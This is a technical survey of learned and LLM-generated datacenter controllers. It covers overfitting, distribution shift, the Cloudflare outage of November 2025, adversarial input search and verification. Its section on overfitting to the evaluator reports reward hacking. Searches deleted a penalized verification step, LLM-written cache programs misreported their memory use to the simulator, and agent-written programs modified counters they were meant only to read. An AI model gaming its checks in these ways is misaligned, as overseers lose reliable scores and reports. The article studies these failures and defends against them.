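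A policy can satisfy the guarantees and still perform badly. One candidate emptied lightly loaded machines to save money. Because almost every machine looked lightly loaded, it moved services 2,052 times in two simulated days, within the limit of 5,760, and services were down or overloaded 61% of the time. The evaluator gave the candidate a very poor score and the search dropped it, but running it on a live system would have disrupted real services.

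The layer's value became clear only when interruptions were far more frequent than normal, so an operator who tested only under normal conditions would have had good reason to remove it. At normal interruption rates, removing the layer let premium services use spot capacity, which cut costs by 70% and hardly changed premium downtime. When Ding and Wang multiplied the rates by ten, premium services without the layer were down or overloaded 97.68% of the time. With the layer, the figure stayed at 0.17% and costs roughly doubled.

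Ding and Wang developed the winning policy, which is about 40 lines long, on two days of traces from PlanetLab, a research network, then tested it on other days and on two other datasets. Its score, which combines costs and downtime penalties, was 6% to 10% better than that of a greedy rule that picks the cheapest machine after adjusting for interruption risk. Without the downtime penalties, the greedy rule cost less on all three datasets, so the policy's advantage depends on how heavily the score penalizes premium downtime.

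The policy also handled a change in interruption rates better than the greedy rule. It ranks machines for standard services mainly by price + 10h, where h is the chance of an interruption in one step. The greedy rule uses 50 instead of 10. When interruptions were four times as frequent, the greedy rule gave up cheap spot capacity and cost $1,445, about twice as much as the generated policy. An earlier candidate policy had used 216 because the model had confused costs per service with costs per machine, a mistake it corrected after receiving the cost breakdown. All these results come from simulation, with prices from a single day and assumed interruption rates for two of the three providers.

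### Overfitting to the evaluator

Engineers can inspect, debug and roll back a rule written as code, but an automated search still selects the rule by its score on past workloads in one evaluator. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on a range of systems problems and found two kinds of overfitting. Some programs suited only the workloads in the evaluator. A rule for renting spot capacity, developed on a single pattern of availability, did worse on other patterns. Other programs exploited loopholes in the evaluator, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In one experiment, the score penalized errors in a verification step, and the search removed the step.

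In the Vulcan paper, Dwivedula and colleagues describe reward hacking in caching. They let Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite whole cache algorithms in a simulator, instead of a single priority function. Several of the resulting programs, including the one with the best score, reported storing 16 bytes of extra data per object but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let these programs keep more objects than the cache could hold. With the error fixed, the best program was only about as good as several hand-written algorithms. In a separate test, a coding agent produced ten programs, four of which changed counters they were only supposed to read. One also contained a memory error that never occurred during testing.

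They address this by letting the model write only small decision functions in a restricted language without pointers, recursion or unbounded loops. Every program in this language finishes and uses memory safely, which closes the gap in HELIOS's fourth guarantee. Trusted code handles the bookkeeping, so a program can no longer misreport its own size, though it can still evict the wrong objects.

The choice of score matters too, even with an accurate simulator. Most of these searches maximize average performance, and *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) warns that they often ignore important corner cases. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of maximizing the average, using requests to language models in Microsoft's cloud. A rule had to accept or reject each request for a batch of limited capacity, without knowing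 how many more would come. The search used two days of requests, and the tests used five later days. Rules chosen for their average gain admitted 29.8% more value than first come, first served, but did worse on 7.5% of request streams. They rejected small requests while waiting for larger ones, which did not arrive when the stream was short.

Karimi and colleagues propose a different score. For each workload, they calculate

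Δ = (cost of the new rule) − (cost of the old rule),

and average Δ over the 5% of workloads where it is highest. Suppose one candidate saves 10 units on 95 workloads out of 100 and costs 30 more on the other five, while another saves 4 units on all of them. Their averages are −8 and −4, so an ordinary search would keep the first. On the worst 5%, the figures are +30 and −4, so the new score favours the second. A negative score also means that the average over all workloads is negative, because the worst cases cannot be better than the average.

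This score also limits the performance gap. The new rule's gap on any workload is the old rule's gap plus Δ, and the worst-5% average of a sum is at most the sum of the two worst-5% averages. If the score is negative, the new rule's worst-5% average gap is therefore smaller than the old rule's, and checking this doesn't require computing the optimum. The table shows results on the five later days, averaged over five searches for each score.

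| How the search scored rules | Average gain | Streams where the rule did worse | Average change on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% loss |
| Average gain, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | 12.2% loss |
| Worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% gain |
| None (a published human-designed rule) | 6.2% | 0% | 2.4% gain |

Adding difficult streams did not help, because the search could still offset losses on them with gains elsewhere. The safer rules had less than half the average gain, but they still did better than the human-designed one. Karimi and colleagues did not find this trade-off when they generated rules for packing VMs. Even the rules chosen for their average gain beat the old rule on the worst 5% of workloads, and using the new score improved both the average and the worst-5% results.

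They also test each finished rule on about 28,000 fresh workloads and certify it if they can be 99% confident that its true score is negative. Of 35 searches on seven problems, 24 produced a rule that passed. The certificate applies only to workloads from the same distribution, so an operator would need a new one if that distribution shifted.

### Longer code and hidden weaknesses

Cheng and colleagues report that they could easily understand the programs in all their case studies, and argue that this makes correctness easier to check. But the search does not favor short programs unless brevity raises the score. In *AIChilles*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a rule for placing language models on GPUs. The human-written version had 45 lines and placed each model on the least loaded GPU. One search system, Engram, turned it into a 456-line program that tried many orders and placement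 rules, then repeatedly swapped models between GPUs. This program scored higher on the benchmark, but took much longer to run as the number of GPUs grew and did worse than the original on some new workloads. A 66-line version from OpenEvolve had the same two problems, so keeping the code short was not enough to prevent them.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 generated programs from three search systems on five tasks, looking for valid workloads on which a program did worse than the human-written original. They found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25 cases the program was much slower, in 11 it used much more memory, in 7 it crashed or gave an invalid result, and in 6 its solution was worse. Generated code can therefore make decisions late even when it doesn't run a neural network. One program crashed because it always took the 20 most heavily loaded items from a list, even when the list had only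 eight. A careful reviewer could have found that bug, but the worse solutions depended on combinations of workload properties that are hard to predict from the code.

Warning the language model in the prompt about such weaknesses did not prevent them. Zhou and colleagues then made their search for weaknesses part of the evaluator, which subtracted 100 points from any program with a known weakness. That search found no weaknesses in the final programs, though a different search might. With the stricter evaluator, the gain over the human-written rule fell from 19% to zero on GPU placement and from 49% to 3.9% on ordering database transactions, but it rose from 12% to 21% on a load-balancing task.

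## Why learned controllers fail on unfamiliar workloads

The generated programs that Zhou and colleagues tested had weaknesses on workloads that the original searches had not used to score them. Controllers that run a trained model can also fail on unfamiliar workloads, for several reasons. Inputs can fall outside the range of the training data, and a controller's own decisions can change what it observes next. The training simulator may differ from the real network. New software or hardware can make a model outdated, and users can shape the model's inputs to their advantage. The damage from any of these problems depends heavily on how busy the system is.

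### Small errors near capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one server and jobs of random length that arrive at random times. If λ is the average arrival rate and μ is the rate at which a busy server finishes jobs, the load is ρ = λ/μ. Let pₙ be the share of time during which n jobs are in the system, including the one in service. In the long run, the number of jobs rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so λpₙ = μpₙ₊₁. Each share is therefore ρ times the previous one, and because the shares add up to 1, pₙ = (1 − ρ)ρⁿ. The mean number of jobs is

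Σ n · pₙ = ρ/(1 − ρ).

This gives 1.5 jobs at 60% load, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

Suppose a controller divides jobs between two such servers, and a prediction error shifts five percentage points of load from one to the other. If both should have been at 60% load, they end up at 65% and 55%, and the total number of jobs rises by about 3%. If both should have been at 90%, they end up at 95% and 85%, and the total rises by 37%, from 18 to almost 25. A model can therefore look accurate in a test at moderate load and still cause long delays in a busy hour. Decima's results fit this pattern, since the version trained on a quiet workload performed worse than a heuristic when jobs arrived more often. Real traffic comes in bursts, which make queues longer than the formula predicts, though senders that slow down when they detect congestion offset some of this.

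### Inputs outside the training range

Training fits a model to its training data but does little to control its output on other inputs. Suppose engineers measure the queue above at loads between 40% and 60% and draw a straight line through the measurements at the two ends, 0.67 and 1.5 jobs. Within that range, the line is off by at most about a tenth of a job. But at 90% load it predicts 2.75 jobs instead of 9, and at 95% it predicts about 3 instead of 19.

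More flexible models have the same problem. The output of a small neural network like NuevoMatch's consists of straight segments, so it continues in a straight line beyond the last bend. A decision tree gives the same answer for every load above its highest split, and here that answer would be at most 1.5 jobs. All three models would underestimate the queue most at the highest loads, where mistakes do the most harm.

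An input can also be unfamiliar even when every number in it is within the usual range. For example, a cluster may have run a few large jobs at night and many small ones by day, but never many large ones at once. Checking each number separately would miss this new combination.

In *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering*, Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) compared DOTE with their own system, Symphony, which uses no learning. They designed Symphony for cloud networks divided into slices, each with its own controller, so that a faulty controller can disrupt only part of the traffic. Each controller estimates demand across the whole network from its own measurements. In one large commercial network, two controllers' estimates for the same period differed by more than 10% for a quarter of all pairs of sites.

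Ordinary solvers can turn such small differences into large ones, because a slight change in a linear program's input can move the best solution to a completely different split of traffic. One controller might put 100 gigabits per second on a first path and 50 on a second, while another does the reverse. A router in the second controller's slice then receives 100 gigabits per second on a path where its controller planned for 50. According to Devraj and colleagues, such conflicts can overload links by more than 30%.

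Symphony adds a penalty to the solver's objective,

k · Σ uₑ²,

where uₑ is the utilization of link e and k is a fixed weight. If two links can carry some traffic either as 1 and 0 or as 0.5 and 0.5, the squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the even split. It also limits how far the solution can move. If x(d) is the allocation for demands d, there is a constant L such that

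‖x(d₁) − x(d₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖d₁ − d₂‖

for any two sets of demands. Small differences between estimates can therefore cause only proportionally small differences between allocations. DOTE has no such guarantee.

To compare DOTE with Symphony, Devraj and colleagues trained one DOTE model per slice on 300 consecutive traffic matrices from a large content provider, then tested both systems on 100 later matrices. When the goal was to minimize the maximum link utilization, DOTE performed about as well as Symphony on randomly chosen matrices but worse on those that differed most from the training data. When the goal was to maximize throughput, DOTE performed worse even on the random selection.

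The result supports the worry about unfamiliar inputs, but it is a poor measure of how large the problem is. Devraj and colleagues show the gaps only in graphs, and they built the rival system, Symphony. At the usual rate of one matrix every five to ten minutes, 300 matrices cover only one or two days, whereas DOTE's designers used weeks of traffic. Symphony also had an easier task, because its input was the current demands with small errors added. On a live network it would have to rely on a forecast, which can be far off when demand jumps.

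### Decisions that change later observations

A scheduler's choice now determines which jobs are still waiting at its next decision. One poor choice can therefore lead to a situation that was rare in training, where the next choice is more likely to be poor as well. In an extreme case, a controller makes a mistake with probability ε in familiar situations, but after its first mistake it never returns to them and gets every later decision wrong. The expected number of wrong decisions in T steps is then

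Σ (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ), for t = 1, …, T.

With ε = 0.1% and T = 1,000, the expected number of errors is about 368, compared with 1 if the controller had stayed in familiar situations. The rare errors that keep Google's hosts occupied accumulate differently, because a wrong prediction for one VM does not make the next prediction worse.

Real systems usually recover, but slowly under heavy load. A server that receives jobs at rate λ and can complete them at rate μ takes B/(μ − λ) on average to clear a backlog of B jobs. For 100 jobs, that is 250 times the average job length at 60% load and 2,000 times at 95%. A controller trained only with short queues would face unfamiliar inputs for eight times as long at the higher load.

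A controller's decisions can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose an allocator puts VMs with a low predicted processor load on crowded hosts. Some of these VMs need more processor time than predicted but cannot get it, so their recorded use is low. The prediction then appears correct, and retraining reinforces the mistake. An operator could detect this by placing a few of these VMs, chosen at random, on uncrowded hosts and comparing their use with that of the VMs on crowded hosts.

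### Simulators that differ from the real network

Reinforcement learning needs an environment that responds to the controller's decisions, because recorded data cannot show what would have happened after a different decision. Most developers therefore train in a simulator. The strongest test of this practice was done in video streaming over the internet, so it applies to datacenters only by analogy.

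In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) ran Puffer, a public website that streams television. The site cuts each video into chunks of about two seconds and keeps several versions of each chunk, and an algorithm chooses which version to send. Larger versions look better, but playback stalls if a chunk arrives after the player has used up its stored video. Puffer randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms, and viewers did not know which.

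BBA is a simple rule that chooses a version based on how much video the player has stored. MPC plans several chunks ahead, using a prediction based on the speed of the last five chunks. RobustMPC is a more cautious variant. Pensieve is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds. Fugu, which Yan and colleagues designed, uses MPC's planner but replaces the prediction with a neural network that estimates how long each version of a chunk would take to arrive, trained on Puffer's own traffic. The table shows results from eight months of 2019, covering 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video.

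| Algorithm | Share of time stalled | Picture quality (decibels, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu (predictor trained on live traffic) | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA (simple rule) | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve (trained in simulation) | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Pensieve had worse picture quality than the simple rule. It stalled slightly less, but the difference was within the margin of error. Fugu was the only algorithm that beat the rule on both measures.

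To isolate the effect of the training environment, Yan and colleagues also trained a copy of Fugu in an emulator, which ran the real streaming software over an artificial link with recorded speeds. On live traffic, this copy did far worse than every other algorithm. It had the same design as the successful version, so the difference must come from the training data. Emulator tests also predicted live results poorly. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture quality, but neither led on live traffic.

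Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on more realistic recordings, the connection speeds of Puffer's own viewers. It improved but remained significantly worse than BBA and Fugu in a month-long trial. In a recording, the speed at each moment is fixed whatever the algorithm sends, but on a real connection it depends partly on the size of the chunk and on other traffic that reacts to the chunk.

Training Pensieve directly on live viewers would avoid the simulator but take a very long time. Only 4% of streams stalled, and Yan and colleagues calculate that it takes about two years of video to reliably distinguish two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15%. A reinforcement learner would have to detect many such differences. Fugu's predictor has an easier task because each chunk's actual arrival time gives it a correct answer within seconds.

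The comparison was not entirely fair to Pensieve, which maximized the amount of data per second of video rather than the picture quality measure in the table. The other four algorithms also received information about the quality of upcoming chunks. Puffer ran from a single university server, over internet connections that vary more than the links in a datacenter. A datacenter operator can measure its own switches and build a more realistic simulator, but one wrong assumption can still matter. NVIDIA's neural network for congestion control did well only in a simulator that assumed too short a delay.

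### Models made stale by changing systems

A model can also fail after performing well in production for months. Researchers distinguish two kinds of change. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as when customers start to request more large VMs. In *concept drift*, the right answers change, as when a software upgrade doubles the processor use of VMs that look the same as before. Old records remain correct after a covariate shift, even if too few of them resemble the new inputs, but concept drift makes some of them misleading, and the model has to unlearn them.

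In *Matchmaker*, Mallick, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) examined two models in production at Microsoft Azure. One helps route reports of network problems by predicting whether a particular engineering team is responsible. Microsoft retrained it every week and gave recent reports more weight, but over 50 weeks its accuracy repeatedly dropped, by up to 40%. At times it was so unstable that people had to take over the routing, which was slower and more expensive. The other model predicts whether a new VM will use its processors heavily. Microsoft retrained it every day, and drift was milder. But small drops in accuracy still cost money, because an allocator that cannot rely on the predictions has to leave more spare capacity on each host.

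Mallick and colleagues name system upgrades, configuration changes, new workloads and surges in demand as typical causes of these drops. Frequent retraining did not prevent them, partly because the right answers arrive late. Engineers have to find the cause of a network problem before anyone knows which team was responsible, and this can take from several hours to a week. The delay is longer for VM lifetimes, which are known only once the VM stops. If customers begin to keep a certain type of VM for three months, the first complete records appear three months later.

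Matchmaker, proposed by Mallick and colleagues, keeps models trained on different past periods and chooses one for each new input without waiting for new answers. It chooses based on how closely the period's data resemble the input and how well the model did on the latest batch of data with known answers. Matchmaker reduced the average cost of problem routing by 18%, and Microsoft began to deploy it for that task. For processor use, it saved only 1%, and Microsoft kept its existing method. Mallick and colleagues acknowledge that Matchmaker cannot help with data unlike any it has seen, and they consider a drop in accuracy unavoidable when such data first appear.

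### Evidence that drift is often slow

Other production models have aged much better. On Puffer, Yan and colleagues compared a version of Fugu retrained daily with versions up to 11 months old. Across 490,596 streams, they found no benefit from the newer training data and concluded that daily retraining was unnecessary. Retraining also took little compute, about six hours on one 48-core server. DOTE's performance declined only slowly in most of its four-week tests, and Google's model of VM lifetimes was still accurate after a month.

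These results all concern systems that changed gradually, with roughly the same users, software and equipment throughout. Fugu has another advantage: its inputs include the recent speed of the viewer's connection, so if the connection slows down, the prediction changes immediately, without retraining.

A quiet period is also weak evidence about rare, sudden changes. If each week brings a disruptive change with probability q, independently of other weeks, the chance of four quiet weeks is (1 − q)⁴. This is above 5% for any q up to about 53%, so a four-week test cannot rule out a disruptive change every other week on average. By the same 5% threshold, eleven quiet months would limit q to about 6%, but only for the system under test. Regular retraining therefore seems to be enough for gradual change, but it offers no protection in the first hours after a new type of server arrives, when errors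 can be as large as those Gohil and colleagues measured.

### Users who shape the inputs

Unlike drift, some workload changes are deliberate, because users sometimes try to gain an advantage from the scheduler. Suppose a scheduler predicts the length of a job from its name and runs short jobs first. In the training data, the names reflect what the jobs do, because nobody had a reason to choose misleading ones. Once users realize that the name affects the waiting time, some will give long jobs the names of short ones. Scheduling by name thus breaks the relationship between name and length that the model learned. TRAIL, the scheduler for language-model requests, has the same kind of weakness.

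High average accuracy does little to protect a scheduler from users who exploit its prediction errors, and the same would be true of a firewall that used TaNG. Retraining can remove one such error, but users can then find another. Designers can reduce the incentive to look for errors by using inputs that are hard to fake, such as the time a job has already run, or by moving jobs to a lower priority once they exceed their predicted length. PIAS similarly lowers a flow's priority as it sends more bytes.

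Operators who face attackers therefore want to update their models quickly, but rapid updates are risky too.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare protects websites and speeds up their delivery by passing visitors' requests through its own network. A machine learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (a program that visits sites automatically), and website owners can block requests based on the score. A *feature file* lists the request characteristics that the model uses as inputs. Attackers change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network.

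According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), this file brought down much of the network on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions of a database. The query that builds the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, and after the change it returned many entries twice. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit.

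Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The new version did not handle the error and crashed, so visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so website owners who used the score to block bots also blocked many human visitors.

The cause was hard to find because the network kept recovering and failing again. The database change was still spreading from machine to machine, so each five-minute refresh could produce either a good file or a bad one. Engineers first suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped the distribution of new files, and by 14:30 an earlier version of the file had restored most traffic. All systems were back to normal at 17:06.

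The ordinary code that kept the model up to date caused this outage, not distribution shift or a flaw in the trained model. On the new software, the failure came before the model could make a prediction. Rapid updates spread the fault across the network within minutes. Gradual releases, which Google uses for its VM lifetime model, would have limited the damage but also slowed Cloudflare's response to new attacks. A size check before each release would have caught this file with little delay. Cloudflare says it will now check the files it generates as strictly as user input and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

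### Few failures are on public record

No public post-mortem appears to trace a datacenter outage to distribution shift in a learned controller. The closest documented case is the Azure model that routes problem reports to engineers, though it doesn't control traffic or servers. Its accuracy fell in production because the systems around it changed, and the company had to replace it temporarily with human decisions. Mallick and colleagues give its accuracy and cost only relative to undisclosed values, so the actual losses remain unknown.

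Published evidence on machine learning outages in general points to more ordinary causes. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. Most were not specific to machine learning, and many resulted from the difficulty of running software on many machines at once. Slides from a later USENIX conference talk list badly checked releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems as typical examples, and Cloudflare's outage fits this description.

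These sources may understate distribution shift, however. Customers notice the errors a crash causes, and companies feel obliged to explain them, while a valid but poor decision only makes a service slower or more expensive. Few controllers in production could cause an outage on their own. In Microsoft's and Google's VM allocators, for example, predictions can change only which of several suitable hosts receives a VM. The lack of reported disasters among such systems is little evidence about controllers that make every decision themselves.

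Companies are also reluctant to share details. In *Nothing to Recommend It*, Underwood (2021) describes a model that seriously damaged a company's business, but changes the story to hide who was involved. In the talk's slides (USENIX, 2021), the investigators have to find out whether the model or the users' queries changed, which requires a large sample of real queries that can contain private information. Investigating distribution shift nearly always requires such a comparison, so even a company that wanted to publish its findings might be unable to release the data behind them.

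## Searching for bad cases before deployment

Developers usually check a trained controller on a *held-out test set*, recorded inputs that they kept out of training. Such a test gives a good estimate of average performance but can easily miss rare bad inputs. If a share p of all inputs is bad, a test on n independent inputs contains none of them with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1 in 10,000 inputs is a bad case, a test of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none. A controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so it would encounter roughly ten bad cases in its first year. A larger test set reduces this risk only for the kinds of input that appear in the recorded traffic.

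### The search problem

The alternative is to look deliberately for the input with the largest performance gap. If X is the set of valid inputs, the search is for the input I in X that maximizes

Q*(I) − Q(I),

where Q(I) is the quality of the controller's decision and Q*(I) that of the best possible one. In traffic engineering, I is a traffic matrix and Q might be the amount of traffic that gets through. Researchers call the inputs they find this way *adversarial*, even if no adversary is involved.

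Any input the search finds proves that the worst gap is at least as large as the gap on that input. A search that finds nothing proves little, unless it has ruled out every input in X, the set being searched. If X is too wide, the search returns workloads that could never occur, and if X is too narrow, it misses some that could.

Random guessing rarely finds bad cases. If a controller fails only when ten particular demands are all in the top tenth of their range, a random traffic matrix has a 1 in 10 billion chance of triggering the failure. A search tool therefore needs guidance, and the guidance available depends on how much of the controller it can access.

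### MetaOpt: a mathematical model of the rule

*Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, which needs a complete mathematical description of the rule it tests. The paper applies MetaOpt to rules including *demand pinning*, a hand-written rule that Microsoft uses on its long-distance network. Demand pinning routes every demand at or below a threshold along its shortest path and optimizes the rest, much like LP-top, the heuristic that came closest to Teal.

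Suppose links with a capacity of 100 connect site 1 to site 2 and site 2 to site 3, and a detour through two other sites connects 1 to 3 with a capacity of 50. The demands are 100 from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. With a threshold of 50, demand pinning sends the smallest demand through site 2. That leaves 50 units of capacity for each of the larger demands, so the network carries 150 of the 250 units demanded. It could have carried all 250 if the smallest demand had taken the detour.

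MetaOpt finds such cases automatically by solving a nested problem, in which an outer problem chooses the demands and two inner problems calculate the rule's result and the best possible result for those demands. Standard solvers do not accept nested problems, so MetaOpt replaces each inner optimization problem with conditions that only its solution satisfies. For example, an inner problem might be to send as much as possible of a demand d over a link with capacity c. The amount sent, f, is optimal exactly when f ≤ d, f ≤ c, and f equals d or c. A solver can treat these conditions as ordinary constraints and vary d and f together.

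On a large network, MetaOpt found demands for which demand pinning carried less traffic than the optimum, with a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's total link capacity. Restricting the search to realistic demands, in which few pairs of sites exchange traffic, shrank the gap by less than 1%. In the cases MetaOpt found, small demands did the most harm when their shortest paths were long. Pinning a small demand only if its path is short reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5.

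MetaOpt's method suits rules that engineers can write as an optimization problem or a list of constraints, but not a language model with billions of parameters or Teal, whose neural network and repair step MetaOpt cannot express.

### The gray-box analysis of DOTE

*End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems* (Namyar, Schapira and colleagues, 2024) proposes a *gray-box* method, which needs some access to the controller's internals but no exact model of every component. Neural networks suit this approach because software can calculate their gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. DOTE's training uses gradients to adjust the network's parameters and reduce congestion. An analyst can instead keep the parameters fixed and use gradients to adjust the traffic in the direction that makes congestion worse.

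The analysis found traffic on which DOTE performed six times worse than the optimum. DOTE had stayed close to the optimum on average when Perry and colleagues added random noise to its traffic, but a search can combine changes that all worsen performance.

### LENS: only inputs and outputs

An operator who rents a language model from another company may have no access to its parameters. LENS, a tool from October 2026, therefore treats the controller as a *black box*: it submits inputs and scores the outputs. Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*. Older black-box methods, such as hill climbing, make small random changes and keep those that widen the gap, so they often get stuck. LENS instead uses reinforcement learning to train a search policy. For traffic engineering, it works as follows:

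1. LENS starts from a valid traffic matrix.
2. The search policy, a neural network, proposes changes to several demands at once.
3. LENS replaces the changed matrix with the nearest one that meets the operator's limits. If only nearby sites may exchange traffic, for example, it sets all other demands to zero.
4. It runs both the controller and an exact solver on this matrix. The difference in the traffic they route is the reward.
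5. It stores the result and uses stored results to train the policy, so that changes which led to large gaps become more likely. It then returns to step 2.

This loop usually finds the rough shape of a bad input but not the best values, because a change that improves one demand may spoil another. LENS therefore works in stages. After each stage, it replaces one demand at a time with M other valid values and measures the resulting gaps. If R is the current gap and Rᵢⱼ the gap after the j-th replacement of demand i, the demand's importance is

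R − (1/M) · Σ Rᵢⱼ.

Suppose the current gap is 30. If three other values for one demand give gaps of 10, 12 and 14, its importance is 18, and LENS freezes that demand at its current value. If three other values for another demand give gaps of 29, 30 and 31, its importance is 0, and LENS keeps varying it. Working in stages increased the gaps found by 50% to 1,000%.

The search is slow because each reward requires an answer from the language model and one from the solver. LENS saves time by storing earlier results and by measuring the gap only every few steps. Measuring it every fourth step made the search 2.8 times as fast, but the gap it found was 13% smaller.

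### What LENS found

Alizadeh and colleagues tested LENS on LMTE, the traffic controller built around a language model, and on Teal. They used the layout of B4, Google's network between datacenters. Both controllers were over 99.5% accurate on held-out traffic. The table shows the largest gaps found, as a percentage of total link capacity.

| Controller | No limits on demand | Within limits from the training data |
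|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | about 15% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

Dividing the losses by the traffic that the optimal routing would carry, instead of by total link capacity, gives a percentage at least as large, because no routing can carry more traffic than the links' total capacity. In the demand pinning example, the rule loses 100 units, which is 29% of the total capacity of the five links and 40% of the traffic that the optimal routing would carry.

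The limits in the last column capped each demand at the largest single demand in the training data and the total at the largest total there, but they did not restrict the pattern of traffic. The training matrices came from a *gravity model*, in which busy sites exchange the most traffic, and LENS could still concentrate demand between sites that would exchange little traffic under that model. The smaller gaps may therefore still come partly from traffic unlike the training data.

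The other target was a language model that chooses which jobs to run on 200 graphics processors. Each job needs 1 to 40 processors and contributes some throughput, and the goal is to maximize the total. The model's largest gap on the test set was 4 units of throughput. LENS found inputs with gaps of more than 100, even though it was limited to inputs close to the training data.

Alizadeh and colleagues trained these targets themselves. They built their version of LMTE on a different language model, Qwen 2.5, and trained it on 20,000 artificial traffic matrices. They also adapted a general-purpose solver to the scheduling task and trained Teal from its published code. They measured the gaps on these versions, so the gaps might be smaller or larger in versions trained by the original developers or on an operator's own traffic.

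LENS also matched the gap that MetaOpt found for demand pinning on B4, although it took longer. MetaOpt could also prove that no larger gap existed for that problem. LENS cannot provide such a proof because it tests only some of the possible inputs, so even larger gaps may exist for LMTE and Teal. Within the same limits, the best of the older black-box methods found a gap for LMTE only about a third as large as the one LENS found, so an operator who relied on the older methods would have thought the model much safer than it was.

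### XPlain: why an input is bad

MetaOpt and LENS return individual bad inputs, and an engineer still has to work out what went wrong. *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain* (Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool for this. One of its examples is *first fit*, which places each VM on the first host with enough room. Suppose four VMs need 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a host, in that order. First fit puts the first two together, and each of the others then needs its own host, for a total of three. Pairing each small VM with a large one would need only two.

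First fit makes the same mistake with other VM sizes whenever the first two VMs fit together but leave too little room for either of the others, the last two do not fit together, and each of them would fit beside one of the first two. XPlain looks for regions of such bad inputs. It starts from a bad input found by MetaOpt, samples other inputs around it, and extends the region in directions where many samples are bad. A decision tree then describes the boundary more precisely. XPlain checks statistically that gaps are larger inside the region than just outside, then excludes the region and runs MetaOpt again to find another bad input.

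To explain a region, XPlain compares the rule's decisions with the optimal ones on thousands of inputs from that region. It scores a decision −1 if only the rule makes it, 1 if only the optimal solution does, and 0 if both do. In the demand pinning example, the path through site 2 gets negative scores and the detour gets positive ones, which shows that the rule does badly because it sends traffic through site 2 instead of the detour. An operator can also count how often past workloads fell inside a region, which isn't possible with a single bad input.

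Each of these explanations took 20 minutes for a very small example, and larger problems may have too many regions or decisions for a person to interpret. XPlain only outlines a way to find general causes, such as "the gap grows with the length of the shortest path". The tool needs a mathematical description of the rule, so it cannot yet explain the failures that LENS found in LMTE.

### Proving properties of a learned controller

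A search can show that a controller fails, but only a proof can show that it never fails in a particular way. *Formal verification* provides such proofs. The engineer states a *property*, for example that a congestion controller must not speed up when most packets are getting lost. The verifier then looks for an input x such that

P(x) and not G(N(x)),

where P describes the situation, N(x) is the neural network's output, and G describes acceptable outputs. The verifier either returns such an input or proves that none exists, even if P covers infinitely many inputs. NuevoMatch's error bound is a simple example.

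In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) present whiRL, a tool that verifies properties over several decisions in a row. One system they checked was Aurora, a learned congestion controller for the internet. Aurora takes 30 measurements as input, three for each of its last ten decisions, and then raises, keeps or lowers the sending rate. To check a run of k decisions, whiRL joins k copies of the neural network and requires each copy's input to be one that could follow the previous copy's input.

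One property required Aurora to lower its sending rate if delays had stayed near the minimum but at least twice as many packets had been sent as had arrived. whiRL found such an input for which Aurora kept its rate unchanged. It found no run of up to eight decisions in which Aurora kept ignoring such losses in a repeating cycle, but it did not rule this out for longer runs.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) closed this gap in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents whiRL 2.0. If k consecutive decisions can never all be bad, whatever the starting state, then a run of any length must include a good decision at least once every k steps. They proved that this condition holds under heavy loss for k = 5, so Aurora must lower its sending rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions made under heavy loss.

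Amir and colleagues also proved a stronger result about DeepRM, the job scheduler that learned to hold back long jobs. The original whiRL had found cases in which the cluster was full but DeepRM tried to start a job instead of waiting. Amir and colleagues proved that, whenever the queue contained five identical jobs, their version of DeepRM ranked starting the second job above waiting, however full the cluster was. In DeepRM's original design, however, choosing a job that does not fit advances the clock, just as waiting does, so this violation may do little harm.

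### Limits of verification

Neural networks of this kind consist of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. With n units, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, and in the worst case the verifier has to check all of them. Joining k copies of the network raises the maximum to 2ᵏⁿ. Aurora has only 48 such units, yet the proof with k = 5 took about 4.5 hours, and the original whiRL timed out after 24 hours on runs of nine decisions. Eliyahu and colleagues estimate that verifiers can handle at most tens of thousands of units for a single decision. DeepRM has 20 units and AuTO 1,200, but a language model like the one in LMTE far exceeds this limit.

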